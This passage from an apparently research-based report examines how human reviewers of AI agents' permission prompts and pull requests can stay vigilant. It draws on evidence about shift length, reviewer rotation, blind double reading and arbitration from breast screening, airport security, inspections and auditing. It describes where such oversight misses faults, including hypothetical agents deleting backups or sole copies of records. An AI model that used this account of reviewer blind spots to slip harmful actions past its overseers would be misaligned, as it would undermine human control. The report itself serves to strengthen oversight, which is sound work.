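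The trial, called CO-OPS, ran for a year at 46 screening centres, with 360 readers and nearly 1.2 million women. Software randomly assigned each of about 37,700 batches to be read in the same order or in opposite orders. The centres detected cancer in 0.88% of women when readers used opposite orders and in 0.87% when they used the same order. The researchers designed the trial to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 points, so a benefit of 0.05 points is unlikely.

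Readers did not follow the assigned order for 13% of the women in the opposite-order group, which would have slightly diluted any benefit. In most centres, the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, but the result was the same in the 16 centres that kept it hidden.

The most likely reason for the null result is that there was no decline to counter, since readers were about as likely to detect a cancer in the 40th case as in the first. However, the share of women they wanted to recall for further tests fell from 6.4% at the start of a batch to 4.6% by the 40th case. Since they still found as many cancers, this meant fewer unnecessary tests for healthy women.

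A batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes, though, and readers often go straight on to the next one. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, therefore combined batches from the trial when a reader had taken no break of at least 20 minutes between them. They also counted cancers found in the three years after screening to estimate how many the readers had missed. Over 200 consecutive cases, which took most readers more than two hours, the share of cancers readers caught did not fall. Their recall rate dropped from 4.7% to 3.2%, and their average time per case from 74 to 55 seconds.

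In this later analysis, readers chose when to stop rather than working shifts whose lengths researchers had assigned. Those who felt tired could take a break, so the results may not hold for people who have to keep working to a rota. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women also found a small decline, with cancer detection falling by about 5% and false alarms by 19% over the first 100 cases.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in both countries gradually required stronger signs of cancer before recalling a woman. The English readers may have recalled so many doubtful cases at first that they could later recall fewer without missing more cancers. If so, a reviewer who flags less as the session goes on may be getting more accurate or starting to miss faults, depending on how readily they flagged things at the start.

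The contrast with Mackworth's radar observers probably comes from differences in the work. An observer who looks away briefly can miss a radar signal, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader reaches a decision. Readers also set their own pace, choose their breaks and may care more about the outcome than volunteers in an experiment do. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues warn against assuming that their findings apply to other kinds of monitoring.

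They also provide little evidence about very long working days. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review, describes a study of ten trainee radiologists who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. Serious discrepancies between their first reading and the final one rose from 1% of images to 2% in the last two hours. A larger study, of 2.9 million examinations, also found more major discrepancies late in shifts. A team may therefore need to limit the length of the whole working day even if it lets reviewers choose their own breaks.

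### Twenty minutes at the X-ray machine

Europe's 20-minute limit for airport screeners probably comes from laboratory research on vigilance rather than tests of baggage screening, according to Buser (2023), *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. After 20 minutes, a screener takes a break or moves to another job at the checkpoint, such as searching bags by hand or helping passengers prepare their baggage.

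Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, tested the limit in a simulation with 71 professional screeners. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening, and the other worked for an hour without stopping. Detection did not decline in either group, although the screeners without breaks reported more distress.

In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (2023), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues randomly assigned screeners at a real airport to the usual 20-minute spells or to spells of up to an hour, which they could end early. Over four months, the first group caught 85.7% of the fake threats that the software projected into bags, and the second caught 85.5%. The second group's spells averaged 35 minutes, so the study did not test a full hour. The analysis covered only 41 screeners, whose individual hit rates varied widely, so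 a true difference of about four percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

In the group with longer spells, the hit rate fell over time only when screeners inspected many images per minute. An earlier study by Meuter and Lacherez, which Buser and colleagues summarise, found the same pattern. At more than 5.4 images a minute, its screeners' hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. Buser and colleagues suggest that airports consider spells of 30 to 40 minutes, which is roughly when their own screeners said that continuing became difficult.

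In one study, differences between individual screeners accounted for over five times as much of the variation in hit rates as time on task, workload, time of day and date combined. An airport might therefore gain more from selecting and training its screeners well than from adjusting their breaks.

There is less evidence on what a break should consist of. Buser and colleagues cite an experiment in which novices performed equally well over an hour whether they took ten-minute breaks, five-minute breaks or breaks whenever they liked. The airport study cannot separate the effects of rest from those of a change of task, because screeners in both groups either rested or switched tasks between spells.

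### A shift rule for agent reviewers

No published trial appears to have compared shift lengths for people who oversee AI agents. The closest evidence is that testers refused a smaller share of permission prompts late in a session, though this may be partly because the testers who got that far differed from those who didn't. A team therefore has to borrow shift lengths from other jobs, and it should choose the job whose pace is most like its own.

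Reviewing pull requests is most like reading mammograms, since the material doesn't move on and the reviewer controls the speed. A compulsory break every 20 minutes therefore has little justification here, and it would often interrupt someone halfway through a complicated change. Reviewers could choose their own breaks, with a limit of perhaps two hours of continuous reviewing and a cap on the day's total.

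Answering prompts from several agents at once is like working at a busy checkpoint. Each agent waits for an answer while the queue grows and the people who need the work done become impatient. Shifts of 20 to 40 minutes would be a reasonable starting point, with earlier relief when the number of prompts per minute passes a set level. Relief should be automatic, and the rule should also cover whoever runs the rota. The incoming reviewer needs a short briefing on each running agent, and the outgoing one could stay for the next few prompts.

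A team can test its rule by planting faults evenly throughout each spell and comparing the share reviewers catch early in the spell with the share they catch late. It should choose at random which days have short spells, so that the long ones don't fall mostly on quiet days. Counting missed faults by the minute would repeat the old mistake about handovers, because if most spells end within an hour, most misses will also occur within an hour.

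A team that plants 20 prompts a day would need about six weeks to detect a fall in the hit rate from 80% in the first half-hour to 70% in the second. A small team that reviews pull requests and plants 18 a month would need more than two and a half years, so it would have to rely mainly on the evidence from breast screening.

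## Changing which reviewer is assigned to which subject

Breaks and shift changes don't prevent over-familiarity. If the same four people share an agent's shifts for a year, each may be well rested but no longer look closely, because the agent has nearly always been right. A slower kind of rotation moves reviewers to a different agent, team, factory or borrower after weeks, months or years.

Reviewers who know a subject well tend to look where they found problems last time, as *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) argues of factory auditors. Auditors who keep returning may also become friendly with the managers and start to see things their way. The reviewer of an AI agent may likewise become friendly with the engineers who run it. Reporting a fault can also be awkward for a reviewer who missed it earlier. Someone who finds in June that an agent has been deleting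 the wrong backups since March has to admit to having approved the deletions.

Rotation also loses knowledge that reviewers have built up. After six months, a reviewer may know that an agent always empties one temporary folder, and that the folder next to it holds the only copy of some customer records. A newcomer may spend an hour checking the deletion of the temporary files and then approve the deletion of the customer records. The evidence on whether a new reviewer's perspective is worth this loss comes from factory inspectors, lenders and auditors.

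### Inspectors who return to the same site

Many international brands pay auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. Short and colleagues analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors looked for violations such as child labour, underpayment and locked emergency exits. When an audit team included someone who had audited the factory before, it recorded 6.2 violations rather than the average of 6.5, about 4% fewer.

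Factories tend to improve from one audit to the next, which could make returning auditors look lenient. Short and colleagues therefore compared audits of the same factory and adjusted for how many it had already had. The company chose auditors mainly by language and availability, so it probably did not send returning auditors to the better factories on purpose.

The effect of a returning auditor is small. Audits that the supplier paid for recorded 8% fewer violations than audits that the brand paid for. Each extra training course taken by a team's best-trained member was associated with 0.14 more recorded violations, so two courses would roughly offset the drop associated with a returning auditor. The data cannot show whether returning auditors overlooked violations or chose not to record them, or how serious the unrecorded violations were. Several managers of auditing firms said that auditors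 who know a factory can finish sooner.

Violation counts are an awkward measure of scrutiny, because a low count may simply mean that conditions are good. George Ball makes this point in Today's Medical Developments and prefers product recalls, which are "hard to manipulate". *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) linked 4,767 inspections of medical-device plants by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to 2,863 later recalls. According to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), the risk of a recall was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant and 57% higher after the third. The 57% figure is less certain, because the data include only 171 third visits, compared with 1,285 second visits. Inspection results predicted later recalls well only when the investigator was new to the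 plant.

It seems to matter whether anyone else inspected the plant in between. In 73% of repeat visits, the same investigator had made the previous inspection. Recall risk rose with these back-to-back visits but was lower when an investigator came back after a colleague's inspection. A team might therefore get much of the benefit by alternating two reviewers, without finding somebody new each time.

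INFORMS reports an estimate that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, a fifth of the total, for $800,000 in extra travel, or about $8,000 per recall. The estimate comes from past records, however, and the FDA did not assign investigators at random. Plants whose devices need its strictest form of approval tended to have more returning investigators. Ball and colleagues adjusted for the type of product and for earlier recalls, but some plants may have been riskier in ways the records do not show.

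### Loan officers who expect a successor

Rotation can change a reviewer's behaviour before the replacement arrives. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studied 100 loan officers at a multinational bank in Argentina, who dealt with 1,248 small and medium-sized firms. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and also rated its risk every month from 1 (safest) to 5, so a bad rating reflected badly on the officer's own lending. The bank recommended that each firm get a new officer after three years.

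Hertzberg and colleagues compared the officers' ratings with other banks' ratings of the same firms, to separate the officers' honesty from the firms' changing fortunes. At the end of an officer's second year with a firm, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1, once the other banks' ratings were taken into account. At the end of the third year, when a change of officer was imminent, they were 28 percentage points more likely to default. The ratings' ability to predict default improved just as much where the officer ended up staying, so the cause must have been the expectation of a successor. A separate rating that a computer calculated from financial records showed no such pattern.

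Hertzberg and colleagues explain this with a model in which the bank judges officers by how their loans turn out and how well they spot trouble. Suppose 70% of a skilled officer's loans are sound, against 30% of an unskilled officer's. Skilled officers notice 65% of their bad loans and unskilled ones 35%, and the bank initially thinks an officer is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. Reporting a bad loan lowers the bank's estimate that the officer is skilled from 50% to 44%. Keeping quiet doesn't harm the officer's reputation if nobody else will look at the loan. But if a successor has an even chance of finding the problem, the estimate for an officer who keeps quiet falls to 19% if the successor finds it and rises to 59% if not. That averages 39%, so the officer does better to report.

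The officers' later careers fit this account. Those who downgraded a firm in their third year with it later managed about 15% fewer firms. The penalty was two to four times as large when a successor exposed the bad news, but officers who downgraded a firm within six months of taking it over suffered none. Rotation had no effect on the oldest quarter of officers, who presumably had less to prove, and the pattern was stronger among those who had done more lending. This suggests that a new reviewer will help an agent team most when the existing reviewers have something to hide, for instance because they set up the agent themselves.

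In India, a similar rule had the opposite effect. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) studied crop loans to farmers who kept no financial records and had to repay everything after 12 months. The bank moved its loan officers to another branch after about three years. Loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected term were 10% more likely to default than earlier loans, rising to 18% for the last three months and 22% for the last month. By the time these loans fell due, the officer would normally have left, and the bank could not tell whether the officer had chosen badly or the successor had failed to follow up. Loans did worse even when the officer was due to leave but stayed, so poor handovers cannot fully explain the defaults.

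Near the end of their terms, the same Indian officers became less willing to lend to people who had defaulted before. A successor could look up an earlier default, but could not check whether the officer had judged a farmer's character carefully. Expecting a successor seems to improve only the work the successor can verify. An agent's logs may record every command and approval, but they do not show whether the reviewer read the commands. If reviewers briefly note what they checked, their successors have something to verify.

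### What rotation costs in company audits

In the United States, the partner who leads the audit of a public company must hand over to another partner after five years, but the company can keep the same audit firm. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, used the audit regulator's confidential data on 3,333 clients of six large firms from 2008 to 2014. They found no sign that audits got worse as a partner approached the five-year limit, and little sign that they improved under a new partner. Measures such as the regulator's inspection findings and the number of accounts that later needed correcting showed no link with the partner's time in the job. However, companies announced more corrections to past accounts in the first two years after a change, which suggests that some new partners found old errors.

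CPA Practice Advisor's *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation?* (2020) reports similar results from a smaller study, in which Kuang, Whited and colleagues examined 171 compulsory changes of partner and found no improvement afterwards. They found some evidence of more serious misstatements in the first year or two, but urge caution because misstatements are rare.

These results do not show that rotation is useless. Every partner in the data was already subject to the five-year limit, so nobody could observe what a partner does in year 12. Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may be short enough to prevent a decline.

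Rotation also costs money. One study finds that an audit took about 2.2% more hours in a new partner's first year than in the third, and the fee was about 1.4% lower, so the audit firm bore the cost. *Costs of mandatory periodic audit partner rotation* finds instead that clients paid higher fees after a change, and that audit reports came later.

To limit disruption at large clients, audit firms often have the incoming partner "shadow" the outgoing one before taking over, and the new lead partner then needs no extra hours in the first year. The published version of the study, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, attributes the smooth transitions partly to "costly efforts" of this kind. A team that rotates reviewers without this overlap may therefore do worse than the auditors did.

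### Choices for a team that reviews agents

Rotation intervals from other fields do not carry over directly. The medical-device plants averaged about two inspections each in seven years, whereas a programmer may review the same agent's work several times a day. Counting reviews makes more sense than counting months. In the pull-request data that Yu and colleagues analysed, approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done rather than with the date. No study has established how many reviews are too many.

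Staggering the changes preserves most of what reviewers know about their agents. Suppose ten reviewers each spend six months with one agent. If they all change on 1 July, every agent gets a new reviewer that day. If one or two change each month, at least eight agents keep the reviewer they had the month before. Two people who cover the same agent should not leave together. Gipper and colleagues found that audits were more disrupted when the lead partner and the partner who reviews the lead's work changed at the same time.

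The team also has to decide whether to tell reviewers in advance when they will be reassigned. The Argentine officers' ratings were least informative in the second year, when a change was still far off, and the Indian officers were most careless just before they left. An unpredictable date gives reviewers a reason to be careful all the time and makes it harder to leave problems for the next reviewer, though none of these studies compared random dates with fixed ones. A team could draw lots each month, giving each reviewer a one-in-twelve chance of moving. The average stay would be a year, but about one reviewer in eight would stay for more than two years, so the team would also need an upper limit.

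Even if rotation dates are random, the outgoing and incoming reviewers can overlap, as long as the overlap begins after the date is drawn. Two weeks of overlap every six months would add about 8% to reviewing hours. It would take fewer extra hours to have a colleague take over reviewing an agent for a week without notice and look through the recent approvals, which would also lead reviewers to expect a successor. Some banks use compulsory leave in much the same way.

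When reviewers rotate, someone should stay to keep the context. When an audit partner rotates off a client, the audit firm and its files remain. An agent team could appoint a lasting owner who records the agent's permissions, its past mistakes and the odd-looking actions that proved harmless. This person should answer newcomers' questions but not approve the agent's work, because the team would then again have a reviewer who has seen the same agent for years. The notes may also pass on the last reviewer's blind spots, for example if a harmful action was recorded as harmless, so newcomers could first judge a sample of past work without reading them.

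### Testing rotation with AI agents

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating people who oversee AI agents, as do Mitchell and colleagues, but neither group tested it, and nobody else appears to have published a trial. Mitchell and colleagues propose moving people between tasks, or between doing a task with and without AI.

Moving a reviewer from one coding agent to another may not restore much scrutiny, since reviewers in the pull-request study became more approving of several agents. A period of working without AI would be a bigger change and would help reviewers keep the skills they need to judge an agent's output.

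Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that a missed planted fault could trigger a rotation. But a single miss is weak evidence that a reviewer's scrutiny has faded. A good code reviewer who is given 1.8 planted faults a month and catches 80% of them will still miss one about every three months, and would have to be reassigned each time.

A trial should separately measure how reviewers behave when they expect a successor and what a new reviewer adds. For the first three months, every reviewer would keep the same agent, but a random half would be told that a successor might take over at any time and re-read their recent approvals. A difference in hit rates between the halves would show the effect of expecting a successor. Then a random half of each group would swap agents, and the trial would compare them with those who stayed over the next three months. The swaps should be random because managers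 tend to move people for a reason. Gipper and colleagues found that when audit firms replaced a partner early without an obvious cause such as retirement, the previous audit had more often been a poor one.

Half of the planted faults should be ones any competent reviewer could recognise, such as a password left in the code. The rest should require knowledge of the particular agent or codebase, such as the deletion of a folder that holds the only copy of some records. Newcomers might catch more of the first kind and fewer of the second, which an overall hit rate would not show. The trial should also count how many sound items newcomers flag, since they do not yet know what is normal.

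Each comparison needs about 580 planted faults in total to detect a difference between hit rates of 80% and 70%. At 1.8 faults per reviewer per month, that takes about 108 code reviewers. Analysing each kind of fault separately would take twice as many. A trial using permission prompts would reach enough faults much faster, but it would still need several dozen people, because otherwise a few unusually careful reviewers in one group could decide the result.

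## Having two people judge the same case

Even if a team rotates its reviewers often, each item depends on one person's judgement unless two people review it. If two reviewers each miss 30% of faults and their misses are unrelated, the pair misses 9% of faults (30% of 30%) and catches 91%.

In practice, reviewers tend to miss the same faults. With a correlation of 0.4 between their misses, both miss 17.4%, almost twice as many. (A correlation of 0 means that one reviewer's miss reveals nothing about the other's, and 1 means that they always miss the same faults.) If m is each reviewer's miss rate and ρ is the correlation,

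chance that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

which here gives 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.174.

### Why two reviewers miss the same faults

Two reviewers who have never met may still tend to miss the same faults, because some faults are harder to see than others. Software engineers had hoped that several teams could each write a version of the same program, so that the correct versions would outvote a faulty one. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) proved that even versions written entirely separately will tend to fail on the same inputs, for the same reason.

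The proof carries over to reviewers. Let θ(x) be the share of all potential reviewers who would miss fault x. If two of them, picked at random, work separately, they both miss that fault with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all faults gives

chance that both miss = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared average is the 9% that independence predicts. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from fault to fault. It is zero when every fault is equally hard and positive otherwise, so any difference in difficulty raises the share of faults that both reviewers miss. In each row of this table, a single reviewer misses 30% of faults.

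| How hard the faults are | Both miss | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of reviewers miss each fault | 9% | 0 |
| 10% miss the easy half, 50% miss the hard half | 13% | 0.19 |
| 1% miss the easy half, 59% miss the hard half | 17.4% | 0.40 |
| Everyone misses 30% of the faults, nobody misses the rest | 30% | 1 |

Suppose there are 50 easy faults, which 1% of reviewers miss, and 50 hard ones, which 59% miss. The first reviewer misses about 30 faults. The second reviewer catches 70% of all 100 faults but only 42% of those 30, because nearly all of them are hard.

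A second reviewer adds nothing if neither reviewer can see the fault. For example, when a permission prompt names a setup script but doesn't show its contents, both reviewers lack the same information. Showing them what the script does would help more than adding a third reviewer.

*Modelling software design diversity*, a review of this research, describes a 1980s experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for 48 programs written by AI agents using various models and programming languages. Programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

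Correlated failures reduced the benefit of having several versions of a program but did not remove it. Knight and Leveson calculated that groups of three programs, deciding by majority, would on average fail about a tenth as often as a single program. Some single programs still failed less often than some groups of three. Likewise, a team with one excellent reviewer and two poor ones could do worse by majority vote than by relying on the excellent reviewer alone.

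### What a second reader adds in breast screening

Breast screening offers the best measurements of human double review, because hospitals eventually learn about many of the cancers that both readers missed. Doctors diagnose these "interval cancers" between one screening appointment and the next. *Modeling Radiologists' Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading* (Gommers, Abbey and colleagues, 2024) gives average hit rates for single readers and for pairs in three countries, counting a cancer as caught if either reader flagged it. The other columns in the table follow from those rates.

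| | One reader misses | Both would miss if independent | Both miss | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 29.8% | 8.9% | 18.4% | 0.46 |
| Sweden | 37.0% | 13.7% | 29.7% | 0.69 |
| England | 21.8% | 4.8% | 17.0% | 0.72 |

Norwegian readers come close to the example at the start of this section. The correlations are rough because they rest on averages over readers and pairs. Some interval cancers were probably not visible on the mammogram, and in most English centres the second reader could see the first reader's decision. Both raise the correlation. Fatigue may also raise it if two readers tire over the same images, but reversing the second reader's case order in the English trial did not increase the number of cancers found.

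In *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018), Taylor-Phillips and colleagues examined a year of records for 805,206 women at 33 English centres. The first reader wanted to recall 4.76% of the women for further tests. Recalling everyone whom either reader flagged would have raised this to 6.19%. The centres instead sent disagreements to arbitration and recalled 4.08%, about 5,400 fewer women than the first readers alone would have recalled.

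The centres found 7,055 cancers, including 627 (8.9%) that only the second reader had flagged. That is one extra cancer for about every 1,280 second readings. Double reading with arbitration found more cancers than the first reader alone and sent fewer healthy women for tests.

However, this comparison did not directly test one reader against two, because the first readers knew that a colleague would read the same images and might have read differently if they had been deciding alone. The next section discusses that possibility. The second readers may also have been more senior.

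It is also uncertain how much good it did to find the extra cancers. Cancers that only the second reader flagged were more often ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts (30.5% against 22.0%). The invasive ones were smaller (averaging 14.2 mm across instead of 16.7 mm), had spread to fewer lymph nodes and tended to be of lower grade. Some would have grown dangerous, but others might never have harmed the woman, so that she was treated for nothing, and the records don't show which were which.

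A second code reviewer could make double review look more useful than it is by finding many defects that are mostly trivial. A team should therefore sort the defects that only one reviewer caught by how much damage they would have done, and judge double review by the serious ones.

### Hiding the first verdict

Second reviewers who know what the first decided may go along with it. Screening radiologists in the south of the Netherlands alternated month by month between blind reading and reading in which the second radiologist knew the first's decision. Under both methods, a woman was recalled if either reader wanted it. *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (2014) reports the results for 87,487 mammograms, with two years of follow-up.

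The pair's hit rate was 83% in the blind months and 76% in the informed months. Per 1,000 women, blind reading found 0.9 more cancers at screening, and 0.6 fewer surfaced later as interval cancers, but it led to 4.4 more recalls. That is about five more recalls for each extra cancer found. The fall in interval cancers partly answers the worry about detecting harmless cancers, because interval cancers are ones that caused symptoms. But the numbers are small, and the difference in cancers found at screening, taken by itself, could be due to chance.

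Alternating by month is a sensible design because it compares the same screening programme with itself. The readers also agreed far more in the informed months. They had disagreed about 29% of the women recalled after informed reading, compared with 57% of those recalled after blind reading.

Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied the same question in England, where disagreements go to arbitration. Their data covered 1,119,191 women at 43 centres, and for about a third of them the second reader did not know the first reader's decision. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman attending her first screening, second readers agreed 74.7% of the time if they knew this and 69.8% if they did not. When the first reader had cleared her, second readers wanted to recall her 2.3% of the time in both conditions. Knowing the first reader's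 decision seemed to lead English second readers to copy some recalls but no clearances.

In England, if the second reader copies a mistaken recall, there is no disagreement to send to arbitration and the woman goes for tests. Centres recalled 3.96% of women after blind reading and 4.16% after informed reading. Of the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer in the blind group and 20.6% in the informed group. The share of cancers detected was practically the same, at 82.4% with blind reading and 82.6% with informed reading.

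This evidence is weaker than the Dutch evidence because most English centres used only one of the two methods, and those that chose blind reading may have differed in other ways. First readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blind, which suggests that they did, since first readers had no earlier decision to copy. Cooper and colleagues found similar results in the six centres that used a mixture of both methods.

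Dutch second readers seem to have copied their colleagues' clearances, and English ones their colleagues' recalls. Under the Dutch rule, one reader's recall is enough, so copying it changes nothing. Informed reading could therefore lower the Dutch hit rate only if readers flagged fewer cancers, probably because second readers more readily cleared women whom the first had cleared. The rules may explain the difference between the countries, because a Dutch second reader who contradicted a colleague's clearance sent the woman straight to hospital, whereas an English one only asked for a third opinion.

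Asking second reviewers not to look at the first verdict may not be enough. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, British reporting systems let second readers see the first reader's decision, and European guidelines don't recommend for or against blinding. A team that wants blind reviews should have its software hide the first reviewer's verdict and comments until the second reviewer has submitted a verdict, since a comment such as "nice clean change" reveals what the first reviewer decided.

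### Settling disagreements

The simplest way to handle a disagreement is to flag the case if either reviewer does. This keeps every fault the second reviewer catches, but it also keeps both reviewers' false alarms. Arbitration removes many of the false alarms but also dismisses some real faults.

Cooper and colleagues recount that the Dutch researchers had a third radiologist decide the disputed cases retrospectively. This table combines the projected results of those decisions with the results of the original study.

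| | Women recalled | Cancers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Blind, either reader can recall | 3.3% | 83% |
| Informed, either reader can recall | 2.8% | 76% |
| Blind, with arbitration | 2.2% | 76% |
| Informed, with arbitration | 2.3% | 73% |

Arbitration would have eliminated blind reading's advantage in cancers caught, lowering its hit rate from 83% to 76.0%, but it would also have cut recalls by a third. Blind reading looks at least as good as informed reading with or without arbitration, though with arbitration the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

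Arbitration loses so many real faults because reviewers tend to find the same faults hard. Two reviewers seldom disagree about an easy fault, so the arbitrator gets mostly hard ones. In the earlier example with 50 easy and 50 hard faults, the reviewers disagree about 25 faults, of which 24 are hard. A third person who judged those 25 afresh would miss about 14. The three people together would then catch 68 of the 100 faults, slightly fewer than the 70 that one reviewer catches alone.

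Real arbitrators can do better than this because they know that a colleague saw something, and often where. In Norway, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a meeting discusses every one that either of them marks as suspicious. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* covers 487,118 women there. Screening found 3,024 cancers, including 697 that only one reader had flagged and the meeting upheld. Another 117 women developed an interval cancer after the meeting had dismissed their mammogram, and they accounted for 12.8% of all interval cancers. The meetings therefore caught about six cancers that one reader had missed for every interval cancer that followed a dismissal. The true ratio is probably somewhat lower, since some dismissed cancers were found only at the next screening.

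AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?* reports that an Irish study also found that consensus review reduced recalls without affecting cancer detection. The Dutch arbitrators judged old cases with nothing at stake, which may have made them more willing to dismiss a flag than they would be in a clinic.

An arbitrator in a review team should see the original flag and the reason for it, and should have to explain in writing why the flag is wrong before dismissing it. If the arbitrator simply cast a third vote, the flag would count as one opinion among three. The team can also use the log of dismissals later to check whether any dismissed fault has caused trouble.

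When a miss could be catastrophic and a false alarm does little harm, it may be better to let either reviewer stop the work without the other's agreement. Some industrial plants have protection systems with two separate channels, either of which can shut the plant down.

### Whom to pair

Teams usually pair reviewers at random or by who is free. They could instead pair them by how many faults they catch, how often they raise false alarms, or what kinds of fault they are good at finding.

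Pairing two weak reviewers is the main mistake to avoid. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faults, two others each miss 50%, and their misses are independent. If each strong reviewer works with a weak one, both pairs miss 5%. If the strong reviewers work together and the weak ones do too, the pairs miss 1% and 25%, an average of 13%.

Gommers and colleagues found this pattern when they simulated different ways of pairing radiologists, using a statistical model fitted to the three countries' records. In England, random pairs caught 85.4% of cancers. Pairing readers with similar hit rates reduced this to 81.2%, and pairing readers with opposite hit rates gave 86.2%, which was not clearly better than random. Random pairing already mixes strong and weak readers most of the time, so deliberate mixing adds little.

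In the simulations, pairing readers with similar false alarm rates reduced the number of healthy women flagged by 3% to 5% and did not significantly change the hit rate. Two readers who both flag many women will sometimes flag the same healthy woman, which leads to one discussion instead of two.

This does not fit well with English guidance. According to *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026), the screening programme's guidelines recommend pairing readers who recall few women with readers who recall many, so that they balance each other. The guidelines also recommend pairing inexperienced readers with experienced ones, which fits the simulations better.

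These choices seem to matter little in practice. In *Optimizing the pairs of radiologists that double read screening mammograms* (2023), Gommers, Abbey and colleagues compared six pairing strategies using the records of 3.6 million examinations and found that none did significantly better or worse than random pairing.

Pairing people who are good at finding different kinds of fault has more potential in theory. *Modelling software design diversity* sets out a later version of the Eckhardt and Lee model, by Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller, in which what is hard for one person may be easy for another. With θ_A and θ_B as the difficulty of each fault for two types of reviewer,

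chance that both miss = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so a well-matched pair can miss fewer faults than if their misses were independent. For example, suppose half of an agent's faults concern security and half concern data handling. A security specialist misses 10% of the security faults and 50% of the data faults, and a database specialist does the reverse, so each misses 30% overall. If their misses were independent, a pair would miss 9%. Two security specialists together miss 13%, while one of each misses 5%.

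The partner still has to be competent. If the second person missed 90% of the security faults and 40% of the data faults, the mixed pair would miss 14.5% overall, and the team would do better with two security specialists. A team also shouldn't count on two people missing the same faults less often than they would if their misses were independent. The review describes this effect, called negative covariance, in one rather contrived experiment, but gives no grounds for assuming it in a real application. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) notes that experimental evidence on deliberately varied programs is still scarce.

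The radiologist simulations cannot show whether mixing specialisms works, because they include no radiologists who are good at spotting one type of tumour and poor at another. Each mammogram has the same difficulty for every reader, and readers differ only in how readily they flag things.

*Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a Dutch study of eight radiologists, offers a hint about specialists in general. Double reading with discussion of disagreements found 37 extra cancers, and two breast specialists accounted for 25 of the cancers that only the second reader had caught. Those two also had the highest hit rates overall, so they may have been more skilled in general rather than skilled in a different way. It would be unwise to base a rota on only 37 cancers.

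### Double review of an agent's work

No published trial appears to have tested blind double review of AI agents' work by human reviewers. The breast-screening evidence is most relevant to pull requests, which two people can read separately before the code is merged. With permission prompts, the agent would have to wait for the slower reviewer, so double review makes sense only for rare and dangerous actions, such as deleting a production database.

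To estimate roughly what a team could expect, suppose it reviews 600 pull requests a month, 60 of them faulty. Suppose also that each reviewer misses 30% of the faulty requests and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, and that two reviewers' verdicts have a correlation of 0.4 among the faulty requests and among the sound ones.

| | Faults caught | Sound requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 42 | 27 |
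| Two reviewers, either can flag | about 50 | about 42 |

The second reviewer catches seven or eight more faults and wrongly flags about 15 more sound requests. At ten minutes a review, the extra reading takes 100 hours, or about 13 hours for each extra fault. If only six requests a month were faulty, finding each extra fault would take more than 130 hours. Most teams would therefore do better to reserve double review for changes that could do serious harm, such as those affecting access rights, payments or backups.

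Arbitration would take much less time. The two reviewers would disagree about some 46 requests a month, about 15 of them faulty. A third of the requests the arbitrator saw would be faulty, compared with a tenth of those the reviewers saw, so the arbitrator would be less prone to the low-prevalence effect.

Records of blind double review also give a rough estimate of how many faults both people miss. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) multiplies the number of faults that only the first reviewer caught by the number that only the second caught, then divides by the number that both caught. If the first reviewer alone caught 12, the second alone caught 10 and both caught 20, then both missed about six if their misses were independent. Misses are usually correlated, so six is a minimum.

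The true figure can be far higher. Quinn and colleagues published such counts for English women whose mammograms were judged by two blind readers. Among women with cancer, both readers flagged 3,251, only the first flagged 262, only the second flagged 418, and neither flagged 2,925. The formula would have put the last number at 34 or more. The comparison is a little unfair, because 2,504 of the women had cancers that were found only at their next screening, and many of those may not have been visible earlier. But even if neither reader flagged any of those 2,504 women, that leaves 421 others whom neither reader flagged and whose cancers were found before their next screening.

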